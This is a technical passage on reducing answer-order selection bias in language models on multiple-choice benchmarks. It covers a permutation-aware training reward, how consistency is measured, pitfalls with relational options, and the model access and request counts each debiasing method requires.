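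The new version puts five orders of each four-option item into one group: the four rotations and the reversed list. The script replaces each sampled letter with the content of the option it refers to. Each answer then earns 1 point if it is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong, with small adjustments for length and format. It also earns a consistency reward of $\lambda$ if it matches the group's most common choice, and loses $\lambda$ if it doesn't or if there is a tie for most common. The model learns from answers that beat the average of the whole group, not just the average for their own order.

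The consistency reward doesn't depend on the answer key, so it can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose most answers to the Australian item are Sydney. Ignoring the small adjustments, choosing Sydney then earns $-1 + \lambda$ and choosing Canberra earns $1 - \lambda$, so the training favors Sydney if $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

The researchers trained three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested them with the answer options in every possible order. They report that the method substantially reduced selection bias on seven benchmarks, outperformed competing methods and kept overall performance high. Their consistency score for four-option items is the share of the 24 orders in which the model makes its most common choice, not a flip rate. A model that changes its answer in one order of every item therefore scores 96%, even though every item flips.

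Relational items could teach such a model to choose wrong answers. If "all of the above" is the key and the script rewards it in every position, the model learns to choose it even when it is listed first. The model may then be treating it as "all of the other options", which is harmless in most exams. But if the training data include "both A and B", the script rewards that text even when shuffling has put the wrong options at A and B. Relational items therefore need the same screening before training as before a test.

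### What access each method needs

Many commercial models return only text, so some of these methods can't be used with them. The table lists how many requests each method needs per four-option item after any training is finished.

| Method | Access to the tested model | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| PriDe | Probabilities of the letters | 1, or 4 for sampled items |
| Set-Based Prompting | Weights, and control over how the model runs | 1 |
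| One option at a time | Text | 4 |
| Hidden options, matched by a program | Text | 1 |
| Hidden options, matched by a model | Text | 2 |
| Answer matching | Text | 1, plus 1 to the grading model |
| Student that corrects a teacher | Text from the teacher | 1, plus 1 to the student |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | Weights, for training | 1 |

The student can learn from text alone because many answers sampled from the teacher, each with the options in a random order, approximate the teacher's average across orders. On RACE++, about 32 sampled answers per question were enough, but the student needed about 30,000 questions to match the averaged teacher.

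Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, note that commercial services rarely provide the probabilities that corrections like PriDe need. They conclude that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a service returns just text. This conclusion is a little too strong, since Hanna and Feng ran all their methods through such services, but the alternatives to reordering that Hanna and Feng tried often reduced accuracy.

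PriDe can also work without probabilities if the evaluator samples many answers to each prompt and counts the letters. Zheng and colleagues did this with gpt-3.5-turbo, using 100 answers per prompt. At that rate, the test of 1,000 items requires 115,000 answers, whereas a majority vote over four rotations requires 4,000.
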